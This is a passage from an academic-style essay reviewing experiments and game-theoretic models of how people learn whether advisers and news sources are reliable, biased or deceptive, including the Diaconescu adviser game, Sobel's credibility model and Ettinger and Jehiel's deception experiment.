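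Such a person would find that the slanted experts are right 70% of the time, averaged over both colours, and would treat the station as a slightly worse version of the helpful one. Their intercept would be zero, and their slope would be 1.69, lower than for the helpful station. The participants' slopes were also lower for the slanted station, at 1.31 compared with 1.95 for the helpful one when they saw the truth. A listener who knew both stations would have equal slopes. This evidence is only suggestive, because a mixture of people who noticed the slant and people who did not could produce a similar pattern. Schulz and colleagues note that the slanted station requires two probabilities where the others require one, and that limited mental resources may explain why so few people learned it.

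They compared the Bayesian learner with one simpler model, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which corrects a fixed fraction of each error. In the first experiment, the rule's slopes were too low for nearly every station because a fixed rate is too slow at the start of a block. This result supports the idea that people learn quickly at first and then slow down, but it does not show that they track $b$ and $g$ separately.

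### Noticing a slant and correcting for it

A listener can mishandle a slanted source by failing to notice the slant or by failing to allow for it. Schulz and colleagues' participants had to discover the slant for themselves. Evan Calford of the Australian National University and a colleague at the University of California told people that their information was biased, and most could then correct for it, according to ANU Reporter (2025). Calford says earlier studies found people bad at handling bias because the researchers did not tell them about it. He thinks knowing which way a source leans matters more than knowing exactly how far.

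Another experiment separated the two steps. In *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran asked 200 people to run an art gallery and choose which paintings to sell. Agencies estimated the selling prices. On average, some agencies' estimates were $3 too high, some were $3 too low, and some were accurate. For the first 24 trials with a pair of agencies, participants saw both the true price and the estimate. For the next 48, they saw only the estimate, though their bonus still depended on the true price.

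Participants classified about 70% of the biased agencies correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. This is much better than participants did at detecting slant in the news-station game, probably because the bias was easier to see in the gallery. The estimates were noisy, but an inflating agency's were $3 too high on average whatever the painting was worth, so a listener could find the bias by comparing estimates with true prices over several trials. To detect a slanted station, a listener has to notice that its experts, who are nearly always right when blue is better, split evenly when green is better.

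Even so, participants corrected too little. Relative to an accurate agency, they took about $1.90 off the inflated estimates and added about $0.95 to the deflated ones, when both corrections should have been $3. People who were better at telling the agencies apart also corrected more. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found no sign of slower learning from biased agencies, so participants had not simply discounted them as unreliable.

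Once the true prices were hidden, participants also began to misjudge the accurate agencies, tending to see them as pessimistic if their partners inflated prices and optimistic if their partners deflated them. A later version of the paper, *Under-Correction of Biased Information Results in Distorted Beliefs*, attributes this to people revising their views of the agencies and the paintings at the same time, to reduce the gap between what they expect and what they hear. Someone who corrects an inflated estimate by too little overvalues the painting, so the accurate agency's estimate looks too low and the agency seems pessimistic.

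The contrast effect also raises a problem for the news-station model, in which learning about one station has no influence on how people judge the next. Participants met four stations in a row, and someone who has just left the inverting station may well be more suspicious of the next one than someone who has just left the helpful one. In the model, both people start the next station with the same prior they had at the beginning.

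### Useful but not trusted

After each block, participants rated their agreement with two statements, "I trust this news station" and "This news station improves my decisions". For the helpful, random and slanted stations, the two ratings were about equal. The helpful station scored highest on both, the slanted one somewhat lower, and the random one lowest of the three. The more a participant's answers followed one of these stations, the higher the participant rated it.

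Participants trusted the inverting station least of the four, even less than the random station, whose reports were worthless. But they rated the inverting station significantly higher for improving their decisions than for trust, and on average as high as the random station. Those who had learned to reverse its reports were split, with some rating it high for improving their decisions and others rating it low.

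These ratings make sense if people mean more by "trust" than expecting useful information. Someone who knows that a station is inverting can use it to pick the better policy 90% of the time, but has reason to think its experts are dishonest or badly mistaken, and will not call it trustworthy. Schulz and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and ask whether people would rather pay to hear from a useful liar or from an honest source who knows less.

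Calibrated trust, as defined earlier, concerns only how informative a source is, so the question about decisions comes closer to measuring it. A survey that asks people only whether they trust a source may therefore be a poor measure of how much they learn from it. Someone who gives a low rating could be ignoring the source or reliably reversing its reports. A high rating can also mislead, because many participants who rated the slanted station highly had not noticed its slant and were following narrow blue majorities that usually pointed to the wrong policy.

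### How far the results extend

The stations were abstract symbols, and nobody had a prior attachment to blue or green. This let Schulz and colleagues control how informative each report was and kept political loyalty out of the results, but it also limits how far the results apply to real news. Participants answered questionnaires about their trust in other people and the media and about the news they followed, and none of their answers was related to how they played. Schulz and colleagues suggest that loyalties and wishful thinking may influence real media habits more than the ability to learn a source's quality does. They also point out that studies of individual differences usually need larger samples.

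The individual parameter estimates deserve less confidence than the overall pattern. Schulz and colleagues say that some of the parameters are intertwined, and that they meant the fits to show general agreement with Bayesian learning, not to establish particular values. For example, one parameter pushes reported confidence toward the extremes. It averaged 3.8 in the first experiment, with wide variation between people, and at that value a participant who believes the probability of blue is 0.60 reports 0.83. A steep slope can therefore come from strong belief in a station or from a habit of using the ends of the slider.

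This habit of stretching confidence does not affect the finding about slant, because it changes the slope and the intercept in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. That ratio gives the number of blue endorsements at which a listener is undecided. It should be 3.7 for the slanted station, but over the learning trials it was 2.7 when participants saw the truth and 2.5, the midpoint for an unbiased station, when they saw only the council.

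The game also made lies unusually easy to use, because it had only two policies, like the two cups in Mascaro and Sperber's experiment. Each station kept the same $b$ and $g$ for the whole block, so old reports never became misleading. Participants also could not choose which station to consult. People who can choose may abandon a good source after a few early errors and never find out they were wrong about it.

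Finally, none of the stations had anything to gain. The inverting station's experts kept endorsing the worse policy at the same rate after participants had learned to reverse their endorsements. A speaker who wanted to mislead would have noticed and started including some true reports.

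## An adviser whose incentives change during the game

In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) studied listeners whose adviser had something to gain. Sixteen pairs of men aged 19 to 30, who had first met that day, sat facing each other and played for money. One man in each pair was randomly chosen as the player and the other as the adviser. On each of 192 trials, the player predicted whether a lottery would come out blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which were 75:25, 65:35 or 55:45 in favour of one colour. The adviser had better information, a tip about the result that was right 80% of the time, and he recommended a colour by holding up a card. On eight further trials, the player rated the adviser as helpful, misleading or uninformative.

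The player gained a point for each correct prediction and lost a point for each wrong or missed prediction. Both men could earn a bonus in Swiss francs, depending on the player's final score.

| | Score that earns CHF 10 | Score that earns CHF 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | above 65 | above 115 |
| Adviser | 95 to 110 | 35 to 50 |

The adviser could see the score and his own two ranges. The player did not know these ranges, but the experimenters had truthfully told him that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions might change. The adviser had reason to help until the score reached 35, and then to mislead the player to keep him below 50. If the player noticed and got past 50, the adviser's next best plan was to help him up to 95 and then mislead him again.

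A player who ignored the advice and always chose the larger slice of the pie could expect to be right 65% of the time and finish with about 58 points. With an adviser who always passed on his tip, the player could be right 80% of the time and finish with about 115. An adviser who always reversed his tip would have been just as useful to a player who noticed the pattern. The surest way to keep a player's score down was therefore to give uninformative advice, which three advisers chose to do.

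| Adviser's strategy | Advisers | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful throughout | 4 | 85% |
| Helpful or misleading depending on the score | 9 | 74% |
| Uninformative throughout | 3 | 56% |

Only the uninformative advisers won the larger bonus. The helpful ones said they had aimed for the smaller bonus from the start because it seemed fair to both men.

### Three levels of belief

To describe how players learned, Diaconescu and colleagues used the hierarchical Gaussian filter, a Bayesian model of learning about quantities that change. It has three levels:

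- The first level, $x_1$, is the accuracy of this piece of advice, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The second, $x_2$, is the adviser's current tendency to be accurate, measured in log odds. A value of 0 means that his advice is right half the time, 1.39 means 80% of the time, and −1.39 means 20%.
- The third, $x_3$, is the volatility of the adviser's intentions, meaning how fast that tendency is changing.

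The two upper levels drift from trial to trial by random steps. The third level controls the variance of the steps at the second:

$$x_2^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x_2^{(k-1)},\; e^{\kappa x_3^{(k)} + \omega}\big), \qquad x_3^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x_3^{(k-1)},\; \vartheta\big)$$

Here $k$ is the trial number, and each player has his own values of the three parameters. The baseline speed of change is $\omega$, the coupling $\kappa$ sets how strongly volatility alters that speed, and $\vartheta$ sets how fast volatility itself can change.

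After each trial, the player compares the outcome with what he expected and moves his belief by a fraction of the error. The fraction is larger when he is less certain of his current belief. Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*, give the update for the second level. Write $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$ for the mean and variance of the player's belief about $x_2$, $\mu_3$ for his estimate of the volatility, $\hat{p}$ for the probability of accurate advice that $\mu_2$ implies, and $u$ for the result, 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong:

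$$\mu_2^{\text{new}} = \mu_2 + \sigma_2^{\text{new}}\,(u - \hat{p}), \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma_2^{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_2 + v} + \hat{p}(1-\hat{p}), \qquad v = e^{\kappa \mu_3 + \omega}$$

The term $v$ is how much change the player expects from one trial to the next. A large $v$ makes old evidence less relevant, so the latest result counts for more. In the following example, two players begin by expecting accurate advice with probability 0.80, with a variance of 0.5. They receive four false recommendations and then an accurate one. The calculation holds $v$ fixed for each player to isolate its effect.

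| Advice so far | Expects slow change ($v$ = 0.05) | Expects fast change ($v$ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One false | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Two false | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Three false | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Four false | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Then one accurate | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The player who expects fast change begins to bet against the advice after two false recommendations, while the other is still undecided after four. The first player also regains trust quickly, since one accurate recommendation raises his trust from 0.18 to 0.52.

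In the full model, $v$ changes too. The player raises his estimate of volatility when his belief about the adviser has moved further than he expected, and lowers it when the belief has moved less. The error that drives this second update is:

$$\delta_2 = \frac{\sigma_2^{\text{new}} + (\mu_2^{\text{new}} - \mu_2)^2}{\sigma_2 + v} - 1$$

For the player who expects slow change, the first false recommendation gives an error of +0.22, so he expects somewhat faster change. An accurate recommendation would have given an error of −0.06. A run of good advice therefore slowly makes an adviser seem steady, and a false recommendation speeds up the player's learning when he needs to revise his opinion.

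### From belief to choice

A second part of the model turns beliefs into choices. The player averages his belief that the advice is accurate with $c$, the probability that the pie chart gives to the recommended colour. The weight on the advice is $\zeta$:

$$b = \zeta \hat{p} + (1-\zeta)\,c, \qquad P(\text{follow the advice}) = \frac{b^{\beta}}{b^{\beta} + (1-b)^{\beta}}$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how consistently a player acts on $b$. It is a constant for each player in one version of the model and depends on his current volatility estimate, $\mu_3$, in the other. Mathys and colleagues write the second version as $\beta = e^{-\mu_3}$, so a player acts more erratically when he thinks the adviser's intentions are unstable. With $b$ at 0.70, he follows the advice 91% of the time if $\mu_3$ is −1, 70% if it is 0, and 58% if it is 1.

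Averaging is a plausible description of behaviour, but Bayes' rule combines two independent sources differently. If the pie chart gives a colour 75% and an adviser whose advice is right 80% of the time recommends it, the probability is 0.92, which is higher than either source gives alone and therefore higher than any average of the two. The model also differs from Bayes' rule when advice is worthless. By Bayes' rule, a player who has learned that the advice is right half the time would rely only on the pie chart, while in the model the advice keeps pulling $b$ towards 0.5 unless $\zeta$ is small. The weight $\zeta$ must therefore account for some of the effect that the player's belief about the advice should have, so a low value does not by itself show that the player trusted too little.

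In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020), players had to learn both the lottery's odds and the adviser's accuracy. The weight on each source depended on how precise its prediction was at the time, rather than being fixed.

### Twelve models and how they compared

Diaconescu and colleagues compared four accounts of learning and choice:

- the three-level filter with choices that depend on volatility
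- the three-level filter with constant choice noise
- a two-level filter, in which the player never revises his estimate of volatility
- the Rescorla-Wagner rule, as in the news-station study.

Each came in three versions, in which the player used only the advice, only the pie chart, or both, making 12 models.

The priors were mostly wide, and they were centred on an adviser who is right half the time, an equal weighting of advice and pie chart, a coupling of 0.5 and a baseline $\omega$ of −2. For each player and model, Diaconescu and colleagues searched for the MAP estimate of the parameters. They repeated the search with two other algorithms in case the first had stopped at a local peak.

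To compare the models, they approximated the Bayes factors for each player, then used random-effects model selection, which allows different players to follow different models. Multiplying the Bayes factors across players would have assumed that everyone used the same model. The method mainly estimates how common each model is, giving population weights like those for the types of listener in Franke and Degen's reference games. It also gives each model an exceedance probability, the probability that it is more common than any other.

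The best-supported model was the three-level filter with volatility-dependent choices and both sources of information. Its population weight was 0.78 and its exceedance probability was above 0.99. The other two search algorithms gave it weights of 0.69 and 0.82. The runner-up was the same model without the pie chart, with a weight of 0.04. The evidence for the best-supported model was strong in 14 of the 16 players. One of the two exceptions had a consistently helpful adviser and the other a consistently uninformative one, so neither had much volatility to track.

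This margin does not show how much of the winning model's success comes from learning. Only the three-level filter could let volatility affect choices, because the simpler models have no changing estimate of it. With constant choice noise, the three-level filter got a weight of 0.03, about the same as the two-level filter and the Rescorla-Wagner rule at 0.02 each. Weights this small cannot rank the other models when one model has nearly all the weight, so it remains unclear whether the three-level filter would have won if volatility had not affected choices.

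The fitted parameters suggest that this effect was the larger of the two. At the average values ($\kappa$ of 0.31, $\omega$ of −5.92 and a starting $\mu_3$ of 0.42), $v$ is only 0.003, far below either value in the example. Raising $\mu_3$ by one unit multiplies $v$ by 1.4 but divides $\beta$ by 2.7. Players varied widely, so some may have learned much faster than these averages imply.

### Ratings, questionnaires and results

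The model's estimate of each player's belief predicted whether he would rate the adviser as helpful, uninformative or misleading, even though the model was not fitted to these ratings. The Rescorla-Wagner estimates did not predict the ratings significantly. This is good evidence that the second level of the filter corresponds to something players could report.

The parameters also varied with the adviser's strategy. Players with helpful advisers gave the advice more weight and saw the adviser's intentions as steadier. Players with uninformative advisers gave advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.39 for the whole group. The coupling between volatility and learning was strongest in players whose advisers switched.

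Players thus trusted each adviser roughly as much as his advice was useful. They were right on 73% of trials, well above the 65% they could have achieved using the pie chart alone. Following every recommendation would have been right 74% of the time on average, so their caution did not raise the average score. But it protected players with bad advisers, and advisers would probably have misled players more often if the players had believed everything.

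The questionnaire result is weaker. Three days before the game, players completed the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which measures empathy and the tendency to take other people's perspective. Together, $\kappa$ and $\omega$ explained half the variance in their scores, but with 16 players and two predictors, that figure is very uncertain.

*Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues, 2024) gives a further reason for doubt. In this study, 39 healthy people played a later version of the game twice, two weeks apart. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when each person gets the same value both times, was 0.04 for the coupling $\kappa$. Removing the most influential data points raised it to 0.40, which is still poor. Parameter recovery for $\kappa$ was also poor, with a correlation of 0.44. A quantity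 that changes this much in two weeks is unlikely to capture a stable trait. The task and model differed from the originals, so the figures may not carry over exactly. However, Karvelis and colleagues again found that the model's beliefs about the adviser agreed with participants' own reports.

### A blindfolded adviser

Each pair also played a control game in which the adviser could not help or mislead the player on purpose. He wore a blindfold and drew his recommendation from one of six decks of cards. Some decks were right 80% of the time and the others 20%. The player could see which deck each card came from and knew that the decks differed, but not by how much.

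The three-level filter beat the simpler models here too, with an exceedance probability of 0.98. Tracking volatility is therefore not specific to judging people. The filter does not represent motives, so a false recommendation has the same effect on it whether the adviser lied or passed on a bad tip. Unlike Shafto and colleagues' model, it does not separate ignorance from ill will. Its third level tracks how fast the adviser's accuracy changes, and calling this the "volatility of intentions" is an interpretation.

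Two results did differ between the games. The weight on the advice fell from 0.39 to 0.28, and players were right on only 64% of trials, no better than if they had followed the pie chart alone. Diaconescu and colleagues conclude that people rely more on advice when someone gives it intentionally, because the cards could have been as informative as a helpful adviser.

However, the cards were a worse source for anyone who did not sort them by deck. If the adviser drew equally from good and bad decks, the cards were right half the time overall, while the advisers' own recommendations were right 74% of the time. A player who judged the cards as a whole would be expected to give them less weight, whatever he thought about intentions. The best strategy was to keep a separate tally for each deck and reverse the recommendations from bad decks, which no model in the comparison does. A fairer control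 would have used a machine that gave the same sequence of right and wrong recommendations as a real adviser.

The other difference was that, in the control game, the versions with volatility-dependent and constant choice noise tied, with weights of 0.32 and 0.35. The tie is weak evidence that people's choices become erratic only when they doubt a person's intentions. Mathys and colleagues also found volatility-dependent choices in one participant's data from a sensory learning task with no adviser, where that version was about 1,500 times better supported than the one with constant noise.

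### A drifting tendency or a change of type

The sample was small and entirely male. Diaconescu and colleagues recruited only men so that differences in how people perceive men's and women's trustworthiness would not affect the pairings. The study therefore doesn't show whether women or mixed pairs would behave the same way. *Hierarchical prediction errors in midbrain and septum during social learning* (2017) used the game with two larger samples, of 35 and 47 people. It again described participants' behavior with hierarchical updates, and it linked the two levels to different chemical systems in the brain.

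A larger sample would not settle whether the filter has the right form. It assumes that an adviser's accuracy drifts, but the incentives gave him reason to switch abruptly between helping and misleading. A hidden Markov model can represent such switches by giving the adviser a current type and a small probability of changing type on each trial. *Reinforcement learning with associative or discriminative generalization across states and actions*, a brain-imaging study of how people learn from rewards, fits such a model with two parameters, the consistency of each state and the rate of reversal.

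Suppose a helpful adviser is right 80% of the time, a misleading one is right 20% of the time, and either has a 5% chance of switching after each trial. A player who is 94% sure that the adviser is helpful puts the probability of accurate advice at 0.76. After one, two, three and four false recommendations, that probability falls to 0.66, 0.47, 0.32 and 0.26. The second false recommendation lowers it by almost twice as much as the first, because a single error could easily be a helpful adviser's mistake. In the drifting examples above, the first two false recommendations had nearly equal effects. When the player allows for switching, the probability also can't fall below about 0.24, however long the false advice continues.

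A belief near 0.5 also means different things in the two models. For a player who assumes drift, it is his best guess at the adviser's actual accuracy, so he thinks the advice is probably close to worthless. A player who assumes switching thinks the adviser is either helpful or misleading and doesn't know which. The nine advisers who changed with the score favour the switching account, although the three uninformative ones would require a third type. Diaconescu and colleagues did not fit a switching model, so their finding that the filter did better than simpler learners doesn't show that players thought in terms of drift.

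Neither model represents why the adviser changes. A shrewd player could have noticed that the advice got worse at certain scores and expected the same at those scores later. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this kind of reasoning, in which the player considers what the adviser believes about him.

### Brain responses to 43 volunteers' errors

Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, tested whether brain activity follows the order of the filter's calculations. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) from 20 women and 23 men, who had been healthy controls in a study of early psychosis. Participants watched videos of advisers from the original game and knew the advice was prerecorded. The adviser was mostly helpful for 34 trials, changed often for the next 102, and was mostly helpful again for the last 34.

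The best model was a variant of the filter in which the volatility estimate drifts towards a personal baseline $m_3$:

$$x_3^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x_3^{(k-1)} + \phi\,(m_3 - x_3^{(k-1)}),\; \vartheta\big)$$

The parameter $\phi$ sets how fast it drifts. This model had a population weight of 0.78. The average baseline was higher than the prior, so participants tended to see the adviser as increasingly changeable, whatever he did. The main comparison was with the standard filter and with versions that fixed the learning parameters at ideal values, so it again did not test the switching account.

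According to the filter, a listener must revise his belief about the adviser before he can revise his estimate of volatility. Charlton and colleagues calculated the errors that the model predicts for each trial and looked for when their size was related to the EEG signal. The relation peaked 445 milliseconds after the outcome appeared for the error about the advice and at 535 milliseconds for the volatility error, which is the predicted order. But the relation with the error about the lottery outcome, which should have come early, also peaked at 535 milliseconds. The signal related to the precision of the volatility estimate, which the model computes last, appeared first, at about 320 milliseconds. The precision of the belief about the adviser had no significant effect.

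Responses to outcomes also differed between the first helpful phase and the volatile phase, and did not return to their earlier level when the adviser became helpful again. Charlton and colleagues suggest that participants continued to see him as volatile, which would fit the upward drift in the model. Fatigue or practice could produce the same pattern, because the two later phases differed from the first but not from each other.

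The study adds women, a larger sample and some evidence about timing to the original result, but it can't show that listeners were tracking intentions. Because the videos replayed real decisions, the advice became less predictable when the adviser's policy became less stable, and Charlton and colleagues say that some effects may reflect learning about noise. They also note that the filter has no separate state for the adviser's trustworthiness, and suggest that it could be complemented by models that estimate the probability that an adviser is trustworthy.

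## An enemy who poses as a friend

The advisers in the lottery game had financial reasons to switch between helping and misleading, but the models of the players' learning treated these switches as unmotivated drift. Game theorists start from the motive. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who has to rely on a speaker without knowing whether she is a friend, who shares his interests and tells him the truth, or an enemy, who has opposite interests and chooses when to lie. They deal with each other repeatedly, over matters of varying importance, and after each one the listener finds out whether the message was true. The enemy can therefore tell the truth about small matters until the listener trusts her, then lie about a large one.

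### What a truth proves

Write $w$ for the listener's weight on the speaker being a friend, and $q$ for the probability that an enemy would lie on this occasion. He should expect a lie with probability $(1-w)q$. A lie reduces $w$ to 0, because friends never lie. After a truth, the new weight is:

$$w' = \frac{w}{w + (1-w)(1-q)}$$

Suppose a listener assigns a probability $w$ of 0.5 to the speaker being a friend, who always tells the truth. If enemies lie half the time about the topic at hand, hearing one true statement raises $w$ to 0.67. If an enemy would certainly have told the truth too, $w$ stays at 0.5.

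In Sobel's theory, $q$ comes from the game's equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the speaker and listener deal with two matters, and half of all speakers are friends. The listener states a probability that each claim is true. His loss is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, multiplied by the matter's importance, and an enemy gains whatever he loses. If he expects a lie with probability $d$, he loses $(1-d)^2$ per unit of importance when the speaker lies and $d^2$ when she tells the truth. After catching an enemy in a lie, he ignores her and answers 0.5, so he loses a quarter of the next matter's importance. He can't gain by reversing her messages, as he could with an inverting news station, because she would respond by telling the truth.

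If enemies always lied about the first matter, a single truth would prove friendship. An enemy could then tell one truth and lie about the second matter to a listener who believed her completely. But if enemies never lied about the first matter, the listener would believe everyone there, and an enemy would do better to lie at once unless the second matter were important enough and friends common enough. In between, she mixes the two plans in proportions that make them equally profitable. Let the first matter have an importance of 1 and the second an importance of $V$, with expected chances of a lie $d_1$ and $d_2$:

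$$(1-d_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}V = d_1^2 + V(1-d_2)^2$$

The left side is her gain from lying first, and the right side is her gain from telling the truth first and then lying.

| Importance of the second matter | Enemies who lie about the first | Weight on a friend after one truth | Chance of a lie about the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 37% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 15% | 0.54 | 0.46 |

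The more important the second matter is, the more likely an enemy is to tell the truth about the first, so a true first message is weaker evidence that the speaker is a friend. If 80% of speakers are friends and the second matter is five times as important as the first, every enemy tells the truth about the first. The listener then learns nothing about the speaker from the first message, and when the second arrives, he still assigns a probability of 0.8 to the speaker being a friend.

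The friend's honesty is an assumption, and Morris (1997) points out that even a well-meaning adviser may lie to protect her reputation. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020), which also assumes a type of speaker who never lies, cites experiments in which many people preferred to be honest.

### When the disguise helps the listener

In the two-matter example, the listener would lose less to an enemy if he knew she was one. When the second matter has an importance of 5, he loses 1.91 on average to an enemy in disguise and 1.50 to a known enemy. Their interests are opposed, so any advantage she gets from the disguise is a loss for him.

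When interests partly overlap, both sides can gain. In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) adapt a model by David Kreps and Robert Wilson to a board that fills a post in each of five periods. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 a period to the board. A more able candidate is worth 1 if she follows the policy the board wants and 0 if she follows the opposite one. The board believes there is a one-third chance that she truly prefers its policy. If it were hiring for only one period, it would choose the safe candidate.

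Over five periods, the board hires the able candidate. Even if she secretly prefers the other policy, she values the post enough to follow the board's policy for the first three periods. In the fourth she follows it with probability one half, and in the fifth she chooses the policy she prefers. If she has followed the board's policy through the fourth period, the probability the board assigns to her being sincere rises from one third to one half, and the board then finds the two candidates equally attractive.

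The board's expected total is 4.17, compared with 2.5 from hiring the safe candidate every time. If the board knew her true preference in advance, it would expect only 3.33, because it would refuse to hire an opponent who would have served it well for several periods. A listener can therefore gain from trusting a speaker who is only pretending, if the speaker has to do useful work to keep up the pretence and the final betrayal does not do too much harm.

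Shared interests also make it harder to refuse to listen after a lie. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) considers a listener who follows the saying "Fool me once, shame on you" and never believes a liar again. If both sides lose from this, they have reason to talk things over and start afresh, which weakens the threat. The paper proves that equilibria that survive such renegotiation always leave the listener with less than the best result he could otherwise achieve. This problem doesn't arise with Sobel's enemy, because the listener ignores her after learning what she wants, and no agreement could benefit them both.

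*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) reverses the roles, so that an adviser doesn't know whether the decision-maker he advises shares his aims. When the parties can choose the stakes, they start low and raise them over time if the possible conflict is large and her reputation is poor. Because a biased decision-maker then has more to lose later, she often acts as the adviser would wish, and he keeps giving her accurate information until she acts on her bias. The greater the possible conflict, the lower the stakes start and the faster they grow.

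### When an error does not prove a lie

In Sobel's model, one false message exposes an enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to speakers whose own information is unreliable, so that even an honest speaker is sometimes wrong. The speakers are company insiders and market gurus. As Gelsomini describes the model, insiders can make false announcements and trade on the resulting error in the price.

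Let $a$ be the accuracy of the speaker's information. An honest speaker is wrong with probability $1-a$. An opportunist who reverses her information with probability $q$ is wrong with probability $e = (1-a)(1-q) + aq$, since a lie based on mistaken information turns out to be true. After an error, the weight on honesty becomes:

$$w' = \frac{w(1-a)}{w(1-a) + (1-w)e}$$

Suppose the weight starts at 0.5 and an opportunist lies half the time. Her announcements are then wrong half the time, no matter how good her information is.

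| Accuracy of the information | Weight on honesty after one correct announcement | After one error | After 20 announcements, half of them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.17 | below 0.001 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

If an opportunist has perfect information, her first lie destroys her credibility. If her information is only 70% accurate, two correct announcements after an error more than restore her reputation, and even after ten errors in 20 the public still gives her some chance of being honest. Benabou and Laroque conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out. Honest speakers also lose some credibility when they make an unlucky error.

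### Truthful machines and human enemies

During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured radio transmitters belonging to the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network. The Germans used them to send Moscow accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would still trust the network when the Germans wanted to send something false. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's captured leader warned Moscow.

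Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, used this story to introduce a laboratory version of Sobel's game. The main treatments and variants involved 417 participants, mostly undergraduates in Paris. Each receiver dealt with one sender for 20 periods. In each period, the state was 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the sender saw it and sent a message about it. The receiver chose a number between 0 and 1, then learned the truth. His payoff fell with the squared error, so his best answer was his probability that the state was 1. The distance between the message and his answer therefore measures his doubt. If the message is 1 and he answers 0.9, he puts the probability of a lie at 0.1.

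The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. In the baseline sessions, 20% of the senders were machines that always told the truth. The rest were people, and the experimenters paid them for the receivers' errors. Each human sender had to tell 9, 10 or 11 lies over the 20 periods, but could choose when. Receivers knew the proportion of machines, the importance of the fifth period and that human senders lied half the time on average. The experimenters did not tell receivers that human senders profited from their mistakes. Participants played the whole game five times with new partners.

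A sender who wants to exploit the fifth period can tell the truth four times and then lie. Ettinger and Jehiel call this the deceptive tactic. In the game's unique equilibrium, only a limited number of senders use it. If these senders outnumbered the machines, a fifth message after four truths would be false more often than true. Receivers who understood this would lean towards the opposite of the message, so an enemy would do better to tell the truth. With 20% machines, the equilibrium share of human senders who use the tactic is 14%.

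### Coarse reasoning

A receiver in this game needs to know when human senders lie, but the experimenters told him only how often they do. The simplest assumption is that senders lie half the time in every period, regardless of what has happened before or what is at stake. Ettinger and Jehiel call a receiver who reasons this way "coarse" because he applies one average to different situations.

The coarse receiver then applies Bayes' rule correctly. Of 100 senders, 20 are machines and 80 are people. If each person lies at random half the time, five of the 80 tell the truth four times in a row, as do all 20 machines. After four truths, he therefore puts the probability that the sender is a machine at 20/25, or 0.8. He expects a lie in the fifth period only if the sender is human, and then only half the time, so he puts its probability at 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

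Suppose instead that a quarter of the human senders plan to use the deceptive tactic and the others lie at random. After four truths, 20 machines, 20 planners and an average of 3.75 of the 60 people who lie at random remain. All 20 planners lie in the fifth period, and so do half of the 3.75. The chance of a lie is 21.875 out of 43.75, or exactly 0.5.

The table shows both calculations for the first five periods for a sender who has not yet lied. The last column gives the chance of a lie in the equilibrium.

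| Period | Coarse receiver's weight on a machine | Chance of a lie, according to the coarse receiver | Chance of a lie if a quarter of human senders plan to deceive | Chance of a lie in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If a quarter of the human senders are planners, the coarse receiver is too suspicious for four periods and then far too trusting in the fifth, which counts most. Having fewer machines makes him somewhat more cautious, but it increases the danger by more. With only 10% machines, he would expect a lie in the fifth period with probability 0.18, while the true probability would be 0.67.

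His mistake is easy to miss because his belief about human senders is true on average. Planners also lie in about half of the 20 periods. His arithmetic is correct too, and more truthful messages before the fifth period would only have made him more confident. Correct updating on a wrong model of an adversary leads to misplaced trust, and here the adversary chooses when to tell the truth so that she can exploit his error. To avoid the error, he would have to add a speaker type that tells the truth until lying is to its advantage. After the same four messages, he would then give a machine a weight of 0.46 rather than 0.8.

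### How often the tactic appeared

Human senders in the baseline sessions used the deceptive tactic 28% of the time, twice the equilibrium rate. Ettinger and Jehiel also ran several variants. The table compares the results with the equilibrium and with a model in which a quarter of the players are rational and the rest coarse. The last column shows the share of receivers who grew steadily more trusting over four truths and then turned cautious in the fifth period, as all of them would in equilibrium.

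| Sessions | Deceptive tactic, equilibrium | Deceptive tactic, coarse and rational mixture | Deceptive tactic, observed | Receivers who turned cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14% | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| 10% machines | 7.5% | 27% | 25% | 25% |
| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 27% | 19% | 30% |
| Receivers know the senders' payoffs | 14% | 27% | 19% | 25% |
| Senders may lie as often as they like | 14% | 27% | 28% | 24% |
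| Game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 27% | 5% | 18% |

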